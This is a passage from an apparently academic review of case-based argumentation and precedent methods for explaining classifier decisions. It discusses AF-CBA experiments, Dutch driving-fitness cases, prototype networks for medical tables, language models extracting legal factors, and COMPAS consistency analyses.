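Prakken and Ratsma reply to Rudin in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. They take Rudin's worry to be that a second, less accurate classifier might distract users from correct predictions. AF-CBA makes no second prediction, since it is only used to argue for the system's output. They also think the only way to find out which approach is right is to develop and test each one.

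This answers the objection that AF-CBA is an inferior rival to the system it explains, but it does not answer Rudin's objection about faithfulness. Rudin recommends that people stop calling approximations of a model's predictions "explanations", but renaming them would not help F.

Replacing the opaque system would not help her much either, at least with this refusal, which has already been made. A lender may also have little reason to switch, because a company can sell access to a secret model more easily than to three published rules. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker version of the proposal, companies would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

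### Turning AF-CBA into a classifier

In 2026 Peters and colleagues tested whether AF-CBA could make the decisions itself. For each new case, their program looks for a winning argument for each of the two outcomes. If only one outcome has such an argument, the program predicts that outcome.

This works only if empty compensation is disallowed, because allowing it would let the proponent win for almost any outcome. The program therefore needs information about which features outweigh others.

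It learns this from an opaque model. Peters and colleagues train a classifier made of many small decision trees on the data and use SHAP to score how much the classifier relies on each feature. The importance Φ of a set of features is the sum of their absolute scores. Set S outweighs set T if they have no features in common and

(Φ(S) − Φ(T)) / Φ(T) > δ

Peters and colleagues set the threshold δ to 2, so S must be more than three times as important as T.

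Suppose debt and income each have an importance of 0.45 in the lender's data, and job tenure has an importance of 0.10. Debt and income each outweigh tenure, but neither outweighs the other. The program would refuse F because A forces a refusal and B, the only approved applicant, had less debt than F and was otherwise the same. It would approve G because B forces an approval and the argument for refusing her relied on empty compensation.

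An applicant with F's income and tenure but a debt of 0.45 has more debt than B and no advantage to make up for it, so the argument for approval fails. She has less debt than A or C. Her income and tenure are lower than theirs, which favours refusal, but together they are only 1.2 times as important as debt, so the argument for refusal fails too.

Both arguments can also succeed. Suppose the lender had instead approved someone with a debt of 0.50 and a tenure of 0.90, and refused someone with a debt of 0.40 and a tenure of 0.10. A new applicant has the same income as both, a debt of 0.45 and a tenure of 0.50. Her lower debt offsets her shorter tenure when she is compared with the approved applicant, and her higher debt offsets her longer tenure when she is compared with the refused one.

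In either situation the program uses a default, which in these experiments was the more common outcome in the data. The applicant with a debt of 0.45 and F's other features would be refused, because the lender had refused two of the three earlier applicants. Peters and colleagues mention other defaults, such as the presumption of innocence or whichever outcome has the less harmful worst case.

The importance scores can come from the whole dataset, which gives *global* preferences, or from particular kinds of case, which gives *conditional* ones. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) had already worked out the conditional method. First, the RIPPER program learns simple if-then rules for predicting the outcome. The method then compares importance scores only among cases that meet a given rule's conditions. For example, debt might outweigh tenure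 among applicants with low incomes but not among others.

Experts can also write the preferences themselves. In one of the paper's examples, officials want to know whether an incident was terrorism, and a sophisticated weapon counts against that conclusion. An expert might say that a high number of casualties outweighs the weapon, but only if there were at least four.

### Results on four datasets

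Peters and colleagues compared both versions with a decision tree, which applies a sequence of thresholds, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees and is much harder to interpret. They used data on university admissions, telecoms customers who might leave, terrorist incidents and reoffending. For the terrorist incidents, the task was to predict which were suicide attacks.

Each cell in the four right-hand columns gives accuracy followed by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the outcomes, so a classifier cannot score well by always predicting the most common outcome.

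| Data | Share of cases with the common outcome | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA, conditional | AF-CBA, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.51 |
| Telecoms | 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.27 |
| Terrorism | 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.38 | 0.95 / 0.20 |
| Reoffending | 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.07 |

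Accuracy alone makes AF-CBA look more competitive than it is. Its accuracy of 0.95 on the terrorism data is no better than always predicting that an attack was not a suicide attack, and its MCC is less than half that of the decision tree. On incidents held back for a final check, the conditional version's MCC was only 0.11. No method did well on the reoffending data, and AF-CBA did worst by MCC. Its advantage on admissions is also doubtful, because both tree-based methods did better on the 100 applicants held back from that dataset.

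AF-CBA looks much better on the cases where it finds an argument for only one outcome. The next table gives each method's MCC on those cases, with conditional preferences.

| Data | Share with an argument for only one outcome | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 86% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Telecoms | 71% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Terrorism | 76% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
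| Reoffending | 14% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

On the reoffending data, AF-CBA beats both of the other methods, but only on the 14% of cases it can settle. With global preferences, it can settle only 3%. In nearly all the rest it finds winning arguments for both outcomes, probably because the data contain so many similar people with opposite outcomes. In the cases it can settle, the precedents support only one outcome, and these cases are easier for other methods too. The random forest's MCC rises from 0.22 to 0.36 on them without retraining. A fairer test would score the forest on the 14% of cases it predicts with the most confidence, but Peters and colleagues compare the methods only on the cases that AF-CBA can settle.

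Coverage also determines whether the precedents a person sees decided their case. They did if only one outcome has a winning argument. When both outcomes have one, the program uses the default outcome and can still display a winning argument for it. Someone in the reoffending data would usually see a precedent for their prediction without knowing that the program had also found an argument for the opposite one. Peters and colleagues suggest that a more accurate classifier could break such ties, with AF-CBA then used to justify that classifier's prediction. On the reoffending data, the other classifier would then make most of the decisions.

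Even when precedents settle a case, the argument may depend on the learned preferences. No preference is needed if A forces F's refusal. But if the program treats an applicant's low debt as making up for her short tenure, the only justification is that another model relied on debt more than three times as much as on tenure. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a black-box component in the process, but point out that the preferences are at least explicit, so an expert can challenge them. There may be far too many to check, however. In the 2025 experiment on the terrorism data, RIPPER's rules allowed for up to 115,192 preferences.

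The scores behind the preferences can also be misleading when features overlap. If a dataset records both the number of security measures and the security alert level, adding their scores may count much of the same information twice. The 2025 method can block a preference if two features in the stronger set are too closely correlated.

### Fitness to drive in the Netherlands

The Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification decides whether people are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications, and medical experts decide the rest. Government policy made the office reluctant to use machine learning, which lacks transparency, so it wanted to know whether case-based methods could support the experts. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, tried four methods on 30,584 past cases, keeping a fifth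 for testing.

The simplest method finds the most similar past case and copies its outcome. It measures similarity by adding up the differences between two applicants' health records. For a numerical value, the difference is |a − b| / |a + b|, so eyesight scores of 0.5 and 1.0 differ by 0.33. If only one applicant has an entry for a condition, the difference for that condition is 1. When past cases force exactly one outcome, the other methods predict that outcome. They differ in what they do when past cases force no outcome or more than one.

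| Method | Share of experts' decisions matched |
|---|---|
| Copy the nearest case | 91.8% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise copy the nearest case | 91.2% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "fit to drive" | 69.6% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "not fit to drive" | 63.9% |

Past cases forced exactly one outcome for 2,926 of the 7,630 scored test cases, and 2,742 of those outcomes (94%) matched the experts' decisions. The last two methods do badly because they give all the remaining cases the same answer. More surprisingly, forced outcomes made the combined method slightly worse than the nearest case alone. The two methods differ only on cases with a forced outcome, where the nearest case was right 43 more times.

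Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame inconsistency in the records. A fortiori reasoning cannot handle free text, so 15,843 cases were usable, and only 54.5% of these were consistent. Each of the others had a precedent that forced the opposite of the expert's decision. Using the nearest case works better with such records, because an unusual decision about someone who was not very similar need not affect the result. Staff at the office did find the inconsistencies useful, though, and particularly valued a tool that could alert them to conflicting decisions and to changes in their decisions over time.

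With the nearest-case method, the case shown is the one that determined the output. The office could easily test what would happen without that case by deleting it and repeating the search, with no retraining. The outcome might well stay the same if the next most similar applicant had received the same decision.

But knowing which case decided the outcome does not show which health problems mattered. Like the weighted distance used for the loans, the similarity measure ignores which outcome a difference favours. It could therefore class an applicant as unfit because the nearest past applicant was unfit, even though the past applicant had worse eyesight. A forced outcome avoids this problem. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that the tendencies of the features could also help explain outcomes chosen by similarity. This would be a justification added afterwards, since the similarity measure never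 used the tendencies.

### Classifiers that compare cases with prototypes

For images, Rudin recommends neural networks that decide by comparing a new image with *prototypes*, which are typical examples or parts of examples that the network selects during training. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, then adding up the weighted similarities to score each species. Rudin says the resulting explanations are "the actual computations of the model".

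Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, apply the idea to patient records. Their model, MEDIC, first sorts each test result into one of three ranges that it learns from the data. It then picks out small groups of features, called parts, and a neural network converts each part into a list of numbers. MEDIC compares these lists with its prototypes and, for each prototype, keeps the distance to the patient's closest part. A final linear layer turns these distances into a probability for each diagnosis or outcome.

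In the last stage of training, MEDIC replaces every prototype with the most similar part of a real patient's record and readjusts only the final layer. MEDIC did about as well as standard methods on three datasets, measured by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. It scored 0.689 for predicting outcomes in cirrhosis, a liver disease, against 0.684 for the best alternative. On diabetes it scored 0.737 against 0.745.

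Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate the model with a cirrhosis patient whose predicted outcome was death. This patient had an enlarged liver, but all five of the closest prototypes specify a liver that is not enlarged. The second closest, with a similarity of 0.846, has four conditions:

| Condition in the prototype | The patient |
|---|---|
| Liver not enlarged | Enlarged |
| No spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin | None |
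| Cholesterol of at least 667 | 370 |
| Copper of at least 103.76 | 42 |

The patient meets only one of the four. The distances to the prototypes did determine the prediction, but MEDIC computes them from the numbers its network produces, so two parts can be close without describing the same symptoms. A doctor who took the prototype as a description of the patient would be wrong about most of it. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves list the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the classification.

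The closest prototype may not have the largest effect on the probability, because the final layer gives each distance its own weight. To show what determined the output, MEDIC would have to list each prototype's weighted contribution as well as its similarity.

In other models the prototypes may have no role in the prediction. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, reviewed the use of prototypes in medical imaging and found that some models use them only during training and discard them before making predictions. Other models keep them but add a second route from the image to the output that bypasses them. Of the 101 papers analysed in detail, 26 offered explanations based on cases or parts of images, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

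## Where the factors come from and how reliably they are found

MEDIC could compare its cirrhosis patient with others on liver size, cholesterol and copper because the hospital had recorded those measurements. Every reconstruction can identify only the factors that people have chosen, or a model has learned, before the comparison begins. If the lender's system actually refused F over a missed payment, comparing income, debt and job tenure will still produce an answer, probably debt, and nothing in the comparison will reveal the mistake.

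Experts can write a catalogue of factors and apply it to each case by hand. A program can save labour by looking for the catalogue's factors in the text of past cases. A model can also learn its own features from the data, without a catalogue.

### Expert catalogues and learned features

Every entry in a catalogue such as CATO's is a reason that lawyers already recognise as favouring one side. Applying the catalogue is difficult because whether a factor is present can itself be a legal question. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Machine Learning and Legal Argument*, give the example of *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*. Over 2,000 hours of work had failed to yield a fully functional product, and the court held that the trade secret was not readily ascertainable. If the work had taken a weekend, the factor "reverse-engineerable" would surely have applied. Someone has to decide how much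 work rules the factor out, and experts may disagree.

Learned features need no such line, but they may not be reasons. Mumford and colleagues describe a system that used the words in each case to predict violations of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Its twenty most heavily weighted words included "January", "February" and "September". They conclude that the system was relying on features with no legal significance.

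A lawyer could not use that list to justify a decision, but it is valuable evidence about the system. A reconstruction limited to recognised legal factors would have hidden the months and made the predictions look legally sound. Expert catalogues are therefore better suited to justification, while learned features may be closer to what a system computes. Searching a model's activations for CATO's factors is one attempt to connect the two.

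### Finding factors in text before language models

Early programs learned to recognise factors from texts that people had labelled. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) describes two such programs. SMILE read a short summary of a trade secret case and assigned CATO's factors to it, and IBP used those factors to predict the winner. SMILE worked best with a nearest-neighbour method, so the factors themselves came from comparing the summary with past cases.

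Word counts were a poor basis for comparison, because a classifier could learn to associate a company's name with a factor. Ashley and Brüninghaus replaced names with roles such as "plaintiff" and added information about grammar, which improved the results. For the reported experiments, they replaced the names by hand so that mistakes in automatic replacement would not affect the comparison.

They call IBP's results "quite strong" and SMILE's "much weaker", so reading the facts was the weak link. They also cite results from related programs, measured by the F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct labels that the program finds):

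F = 2PR / (P + R)

Salomon, an older program, scored 0.82 at extracting the offence from criminal cases, using a standard list, but only 0.46 at extracting the legal principles the court applied. The extraction methods of the time needed explicit statements, and an offence is usually named in the text, while a principle or factor may only be implied.

Some of the errors came from the human-written case summaries. In *Surgidev v. Eye Technology*, the opinion indicated that the employees being sued had signed nondisclosure agreements. The summary omitted that these employees were defendants, so a reader could not tell that the defendants had agreed to keep the secret. Labels could also conflict. Courts sometimes discuss both the precautions a plaintiff took and the many it neglected, which supports both "security measures" and "no security measures". Ashley and Brüninghaus kept only the factor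 the court seemed to emphasise more when they labelled cases for IBP, but kept both for SMILE.

Labelling enough cases to train such a classifier is expensive. Branting and colleagues, whose method Mumford and colleagues describe, tried to reduce this expense by having experts tag only 25 of 16,024 decisions in disputes over internet domain names. A program then copied the tags to similar passages in the other decisions. This is possible because such decisions tend to follow a common structure and use similar wording.

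But the small sample limits which factors the program can tag. If a factor occurs in one dispute in a hundred, a random sample of 25 will miss it 78% of the time, and the program cannot spread a tag that no expert has applied. Experts can reduce this risk by choosing representative cases, as Branting and colleagues did, but only for factors they already know to look for. Mumford and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the tags. They report that highlighting the predictive passages did not usefully justify the overall decision, and suggest that it might work better to justify assigning a particular factor.

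### Language models as annotators

A language model can look for a factor using only its definition, without hundreds of labelled examples. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies by Gray and colleagues that extended this idea in successive years. The first used language models to identify relevant factors in case descriptions, the second to discover new ones, and the third to estimate their magnitudes. Estimating magnitudes could restore some of the detail that CATO lost by replacing dimensions with factors.

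The best accuracy figure is the 98.6% agreement between human checkers and the labelling models on Zhang and Ashley's artificial trade secret passages. But those passages were only two to four sentences long, and Zhang and Ashley discarded any in which the models did not confirm the intended factor or found another that did not follow from it. The figure therefore applies only to the remaining passages and does not estimate how often a model would correctly label a forty-page opinion that mixes several factors with procedural history and quotations from other cases.

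After finding the factors, someone still has to determine which differences matter. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* by giving six models from mid-2025 the factors in advance. Each task had 253 problems, and each problem paired a current case with a precedent, both with four CATO factors.

In the first stage, the model had to list every difference that weakened the precedent. In the second, it considered one such difference and used CATO's hierarchy to decide how each side could argue about it. One side can emphasise a missing factor if nothing else in the current case supports the same legal concern. The other can downplay it if another factor does, such as bribery in place of deception. A factor with only a weak link to the concern does not count if an opposing factor has a strong link. Because a factor can bear on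 several concerns, both arguments may be available for the same difference. In the third stage, the model had to find all the *significant* differences, those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay.

| Task | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences | 100% | 100% |
| Decide how each side can argue about one difference | 64.82–92.09% | 30.04% |
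| Find all the significant differences | 11.46–33.99% | 0% |

Scores drop on the third task partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, but combining the steps also seems to cause further errors. GPT-5 had the top score on the second task, 92.09%. If a pair of cases had four differences and GPT-5 classified each one independently with that accuracy, it would get all four right about 72% of the time. It scored below 34% on the third task. This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues generated different cases for each task. In one example, gpt-oss-120b called a difference significant because it missed a second path through the hierarchy, by which the defendant's use of invasive techniques supported the same legal issue.

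The title refers to the finding that models wrote more when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on wrong answers and 3,081 on correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that hard problems take longer and produce more mistakes, so the figures don't show that longer reasoning made any answer worse. Comparisons between models are mixed. The reasoning version of Qwen3 used three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on the second task and was less accurate. On the third task, it used more than twice as many and had the best score, while Qwen3 without reasoning got nothing right.

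These scores come from an older generation of models, and there is little need to use a language model for this step anyway. Zhang and colleagues computed the correct answers with an ordinary program that applied the rules to the factors. Once the factors are known, such a program applies the rules without error, and anyone can check its steps.

### An agent for each past case

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use a language model to read the past cases and the argumentation method that Čyras and colleagues introduced to work out the result. Nobody has to label these cases in advance. Each one remains an ordinary description and has its own *agent*, a language model that answers questions about that case alone.

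The new case arrives as a list of factors. Each agent first decides whether the list covers everything relevant in its own past case. If it doesn't, the agent reveals nothing further, which helps keep the archive private. The argumentation method would set that past case aside anyway, because it contains a factor the new case lacks. If the list does cover the past case, the agent reports which of the listed factors that case contains. An ordinary program builds the chain of attacking cases from these reports.

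Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, five for approval and five against. They made 50 test sets, each with ten past applications and five new ones with six to ten factors each. For comparison, they also put all the cases into a single prompt and asked the model for the outcome, with or without instructions on how to argue. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the outcome the argumentation method would produce from perfect labels. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, first with rejection as the default outcome and then with approval.

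| Factors in new case | Past cases actually relevant | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | One agent per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.25% | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.46 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.36 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.18 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.98 / 0.96 |

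Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The middle rows give this some support, but the near-perfect scores at the bottom are less impressive than they look. A new applicant with all ten factors has a long employment history and significant assets, but also a limited credit history and insufficient income. Every past case is relevant to such an applicant, so an agent that always answers "relevant" makes no mistakes, and the agents did lean towards that answer.

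With six factors, the same habit caused many errors. On average, a little over half of these new cases should have had no relevant past case, which made the default the correct answer. A program that always gave the default should therefore have been right more than half the time. The agents were right only 24% of the time when the default was rejection.

The first question is harder than it looks because the prompt contains the new applicant's factors but not the full catalogue. One past application describes Sarah, who is middle-aged, has manageable expenses, was late paying some bills years ago and is applying to a new bank. Only the manageable expenses and the late payments match factors in the catalogue. Without the full catalogue, the agent has to recognise that her age and the new bank do not count.

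Even when a past case was relevant, the agents extracted its factors with an accuracy of only about 0.80. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had kept a description in the dataset only if a model using the same prompt template could recover exactly the right factors from it, so the remaining errors suggest that the model's answers were unstable. The experiment used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are now old, and newer models may well extract factors more reliably.

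The comparison may also be unfair to the single prompt. Models given all the cases at once sometimes counted the factors for and against approval, even when told not to. Counting was wrong here because the argumentation method ignores tendencies, but it might be a reasonable way to predict a real lender's decisions.

### Deciding which way a factor points

AF-CBA needs to know each feature's tendency, meaning which outcome its higher values favour. This is obvious for a feature such as debt, but for a dataset with dozens of features it is quicker to calculate the tendencies. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma use the Pearson correlation between each feature and the outcome, a number from −1 to 1. If higher values of a feature tend to accompany an outcome, they treat higher values as favouring it. For a feature with several categories, such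 as colour, they rank the categories by each one's correlation with the outcome. Peters and colleagues instead use the coefficients of a logistic regression, which estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

The three past loans show how correlation can go wrong. The refused applicants, A and C, had an average income of 0.575 and an average tenure of 0.425. B, who got the loan, had an income of 0.40 and a tenure of 0.20. The correlations would make high income and long tenure count in favour of refusal, and A would no longer force the refusal of F. This is an accident of having only three cases, but large archives can mislead in a similar way. If people with high incomes apply for larger loans, and the lender refuses larger loans more often, high income may correlate with refusal. A regression could correct for this only if the archive records the size of each loan.

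Neither method works properly when one feature changes the meaning of another. Prakken and Ratsma give the example of a purple colour that makes a mushroom more likely to be edible only if the mushroom is large. Suppose a dataset contains 400 mushrooms, 100 of each kind:

| | Purple | Other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 edible | 60 edible |
| Small | 10 edible | 30 edible |

Half of the purple mushrooms are edible, compared with 45% of the others. The correlation between purple and edible is only about 0.05, but it is positive, so purple counts in favour of "edible" for every mushroom. A logistic regression on size and colour would also give purple a positive coefficient. If the case base contains a small brown mushroom that was edible, an otherwise identical purple one appears to be an even stronger case, so the precedent forces the outcome "edible", even though 90% of the small purple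 mushrooms in the data are poisonous.

Researchers who study legal factors have generally assumed that the factors are independent. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that this assumption may make their method less suitable for explaining non-linear models, in which the effect of one feature can depend on others. This is a serious limitation because many opaque systems are non-linear.

One solution is to add a combined factor such as "large and purple", if someone knows that it matters. Trying every combination quickly becomes unmanageable. The mushroom data that Prakken and Ratsma used had 21 usable features, which gives 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. The conditional preferences that Peters and colleagues learn partly solve this by letting colour outweigh another feature among large mushrooms but not among small ones. But Peters and colleagues fix each feature's tendency before learning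 any preferences, so purple could matter less for small mushrooms but could not count in the opposite direction.

A wrongly assigned tendency can also create a contradiction between two cases, making decision-makers look inconsistent even if they treated the cases equally. In the full telecoms data, Prakken and Ratsma found that only 48.38% of cases were consistent with the rest, and they note that such figures depend partly on how they assigned the tendencies.

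### Factors missing from the vocabulary or the record

A factor can be missing because the catalogue does not cover the legal issue it bears on. Ashley and Brüninghaus point out that IBP's model of trade secret law leaves out copyright preemption. If a defendant copied material of a kind covered by copyright, the federal Copyright Act may displace the trade secret claim. A claim that also involves a breach of confidence would survive, but one based only on improper means might not. A plaintiff with strong evidence of bribery could therefore still lose because of preemption. A reconstruction using CATO's factors would have to attribute the loss to something else, such as the plaintiff's disclosures to outsiders. An expert who noticed the gap could add the missing issue and relabel the cases.

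Facts that nobody wrote down are harder to recover. Suppose a doctor admits an infant with bronchiolitis because the child looks exhausted, but records only the usual measurements. Another infant with almost the same measurements looks lively and goes home. Someone comparing the two files might conclude that the first infant was admitted for breathing slightly faster. If the measurements were identical, the decisions would look inconsistent. More files would not help, because none of them would record exhaustion.

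The omission has a different effect if the hospital trains a system on these files. The files don't record exhaustion, so it cannot be one of the system's inputs. But if exhausted infants tend to breathe faster, the system may learn to give breathing rate more weight than the doctors did. "Fast breathing" could then be a correct explanation of the system's recommendation but not of the doctors' decisions it learned from. To correct the explanation of the doctors' decisions, the hospital would have to ask them what they had noticed and start recording it.

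## Whether the inferred factors are the ones the system used

Comparing similar cases can identify the wrong factors even when the files record every fact the system used, because several explanations often fit the same decisions equally well. Prakken and Ratsma's experiments with the argument game give some idea of how much room for error this leaves.

### How many precedents fit one decision

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* reports tests on three datasets: 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous, 7,032 telecoms customers who stayed or left, and 500 applicants to master's programmes. Prakken and Ratsma used each case in turn as the focus case, with all the others as possible precedents.

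| | Mushrooms | Telecoms customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases consistent with the rest | 98.82% | 48.38% | 79.80% |
| Removals needed to make all cases consistent | 26 | 798 | 16 |
| Average number of best precedents per case | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases with a precedent that nobody can distinguish | 99.83% | 91.52% | 92.00% |

A precedent that nobody can distinguish from the focus case forces that case's outcome. A case is consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome on it.

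The first row also shows how often the method could have supported the wrong answer. When a case is inconsistent, the case base contains a precedent for the opposite outcome that nobody can distinguish from it. More than half of the telecoms customers were inconsistent cases. For a customer who stayed, the method could often have cited a precedent for leaving that was just as hard to challenge.

The third row matters more for inferring factors, because precedents that tie as "best" can suggest different reasons. Applicant A had F's low income and high debt but a much longer job tenure, so A's refusal suggests that short tenure was not needed for refusal. Suppose the lender had also refused someone with F's debt and tenure but an income of 0.80. That refusal would also force F's refusal, but would suggest that low income was not needed. Neither precedent has any relevant differences with F,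 so the method gives no reason to prefer either. Later criteria reduced the number of best precedents to between two and six, but they compare only the cases and use no information about the system.

Prakken and Ratsma also tried the method on predictions from trained classifiers, some of which were wrong. They left out the mushroom dataset because several classifiers made no mistakes on it.

| Predictions with a precedent that nobody can distinguish | 500 telecoms customers | All telecoms customers | Admissions |
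|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75.55% | 96.88% | 95.09% |
| Wrong predictions | 59.34% | 93.51% | 68.75% |

On the full telecoms data, the method found a precedent that nobody can distinguish for 96.9% of correct predictions and 93.5% of wrong ones. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, finding such a precedent raises the chance that a particular prediction is right to only 80.6%. Failing to find one lowers the chance to about 66%, but this happens for fewer than 4% of predictions. Finding a precedent is even weaker evidence about the classifier's reasons, because the method finds one for nearly all of the classifier's predictions, including nearly all of its mistakes.

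The smaller telecoms sample shows that adding cases can make the problem worse. A larger archive is more likely to contain an unusual customer whose case forces an unexpected outcome on many others. Prakken and Ratsma suggest also showing the user some cases with the opposite outcome. They would warn users about inconsistent cases too, because the best classifier for the telecoms data scored lower on these (0.722, where 1 is perfect) than on consistent ones (0.891).

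### What inconsistent records can reveal

Formal models of precedent often assume a consistent case base. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) describes this assumption as potentially unrealistic for real legal records. Inconsistency has several causes, and some are unrelated to how carefully people made the decisions.

One cause is a wrong assumption about which outcome a feature favours. When van Woerkom and colleagues repeated the telecoms experiment without duplicate records, 59.2% of cases were consistent. When they used logistic regression instead of correlation to determine which outcome each feature favoured, the figure rose to 95.6% for the same customers and choices.

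Another cause is that the outcomes never followed precedent. People don't decide whether to commit a crime by looking at what happened to similar people, for example. In data on 5,873 people assessed with the COMPAS risk tool, van Woerkom and colleagues found that only 8.1% of cases were consistent when the outcome was whether the person reoffended. A 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences had not reoffended, and his case alone forced the outcome "will not reoffend" on 4,036 people, of whom 1,765 did reoffend.

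COMPAS's risk scores are a better test, since a program produced them by a fixed method. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores with personal details that ProPublica collected, such as age and number of prior offences. Between 0% and 14% of cases were consistent, depending on the score and how the features were ordered. Such low consistency is very odd for a system whose developers describe its score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum. If the data included every input to that sum, a person who was worse on all of them could not get a lower score.

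The likely explanation is that the dataset lacks some of the inputs. It is missing three of the five items in the violence score, including the person's history of violence. Suppose COMPAS gives a score of 5 for general reoffending to a 30-year-old with one prior offence and a score of 4 to a 25-year-old with two. This looks inconsistent, but the 30-year-old might have a more serious drug problem, which the program uses and the dataset omits. Anyone who retrieved similar defendants from this dataset could still have explained the scores neatly by age and prior offences.

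Van Woerkom and colleagues also examined COMPAS's recommended level of supervision, which depends mainly on risk scores that the dataset does contain. They found that 84% of cases were consistent. The figure rose to 100% when they replaced the raw scores with ranks from 1 to 10, but only because of an error in the data. Correct ranks could have lowered the consistency or left it unchanged, but could not have raised it. A raw score of 0.14 had a rank of 7 while a lower raw score of 0.11 had a rank of 8, which is impossible if the ranks follow the scores, and this error hid conflicts that were visible in the raw scores. High consistency therefore doesn't prove that the recorded factors are the ones the system used, although low consistency is still a useful warning that something may be missing.

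### Two rules that fit the same loans

The lender's records are perfectly consistent and still leave the reason for F's refusal open. Consider two rules the system might be using:

- Refuse if debt is at least 0.50.
- Refuse if income minus debt is under 0.08.

Income minus debt is −0.20 for F, −0.10 for A, 0.05 for C and 0.10 for B. Both rules therefore refuse F, A and C and approve B, as the lender did. The difference matters to F because under the first rule she can get a loan only by reducing her debt, while under the second she could also get one by earning more.

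Someone who can query the system can tell the two rules apart by resubmitting F's application with her income raised to 0.70. The first rule still refuses her because her debt is still 0.60, but the second approves her because her income now exceeds her debt by 0.10.

If the system refuses this altered application, the second rule is wrong, but the first may still be wrong too. The earlier formula, which subtracts a fifth of tenure from debt and refuses anyone above 0.35, also fits all four decisions and refuses F at the higher income. Distinguishing that formula from the debt rule takes another query.

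| Application | Debt at least 0.50 | Income minus debt under 0.08 | Debt minus a fifth of tenure above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F as submitted | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| F with income 0.70 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| F with debt 0.45 | approve | refuse | refuse |

Two queries are enough to choose among these three rules, but they cannot rule out a fourth that nobody has thought of.

An archive can also show which rule is wrong, but only if it contains applicants for whom the two rules give different results. C would be one if C's income were 0.75 instead of 0.70. C would then have been refused under the first rule and approved under the second, and the lender's decision would have shown which was wrong. But if applicants with high debts nearly always have low incomes, even a very large archive may contain few applicants who distinguish the rules.

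### Experiments where the true rule is known

With real decisions it is hard to tell whether a reconstruction has found the right factors, because nobody knows for certain what they are. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions:

1. They are at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man.
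2. They paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks on 2,400 invented applicants, half of them eligible. For each condition, the ineligible half included 200 applicants designed to fail it, with their other details chosen at random. Every record also had 52 irrelevant attributes. On 2,000 new applicants, the networks were right 98.75% to 99.25% of the time.

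To see what the networks had learned, Bench-Capon created applicants who met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied their age and sex. Two of the networks classified nearly all of them as eligible, even the very young. The third used age to some extent but set the threshold far too low. None of the three used the condition on distance. They had reached about 99% accuracy while applying only four of the six conditions properly.

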